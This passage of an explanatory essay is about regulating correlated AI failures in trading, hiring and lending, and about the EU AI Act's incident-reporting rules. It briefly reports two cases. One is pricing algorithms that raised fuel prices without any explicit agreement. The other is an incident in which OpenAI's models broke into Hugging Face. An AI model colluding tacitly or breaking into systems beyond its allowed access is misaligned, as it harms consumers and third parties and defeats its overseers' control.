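Trading halts aimed at AI are still under study. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out whether AI agents cause herding. The options include "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Kohli's cap on agents' combined trading is also still a proposal.

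Kohli proposes that supervisors measure correlation across all platforms instead of checking each one separately. In hiring, the American test for adverse impact also applies to one job at a time, so every employer can pass it even if the same people are rejected everywhere. An audit that caught this would have to follow applicants from one employer to the next, as the pymetrics study did with a single vendor's cooperation.

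Requiring firms to disclose their AI suppliers would be simpler. It would show who is exposed when a supplier fails, which could be a large group. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 use one hiring vendor, HireVue. But a list of suppliers may be of little use for judging the risk of a sell-off. In Kohli's tests on 80 simulated economies, provider concentration did not predict the worst falls. An index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation, though the same model generated both the index and the economies.

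Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the details are unsettled. The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at 2 to 15 days, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidelines assume one responsible system and one occurrence. In their example, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. They want the guidelines to cover harm from interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents.

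The problem may be worse when systems fail together without interacting. If ten lenders' systems wrongly refuse the same borrower, each provider sees one ordinary refusal, which it is unlikely to report as a serious incident, and nobody is responsible for counting refusals across lenders. Letting outsiders submit reports, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose, would help only if the borrower or a researcher could see several lenders' decisions.

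They criticized the draft guidelines. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it isn't clear whether the Commission has published it. The EU has delayed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, most providers of hiring and lending systems probably won't have to report under it before December 2027. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act covered the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but may not cover future ones.
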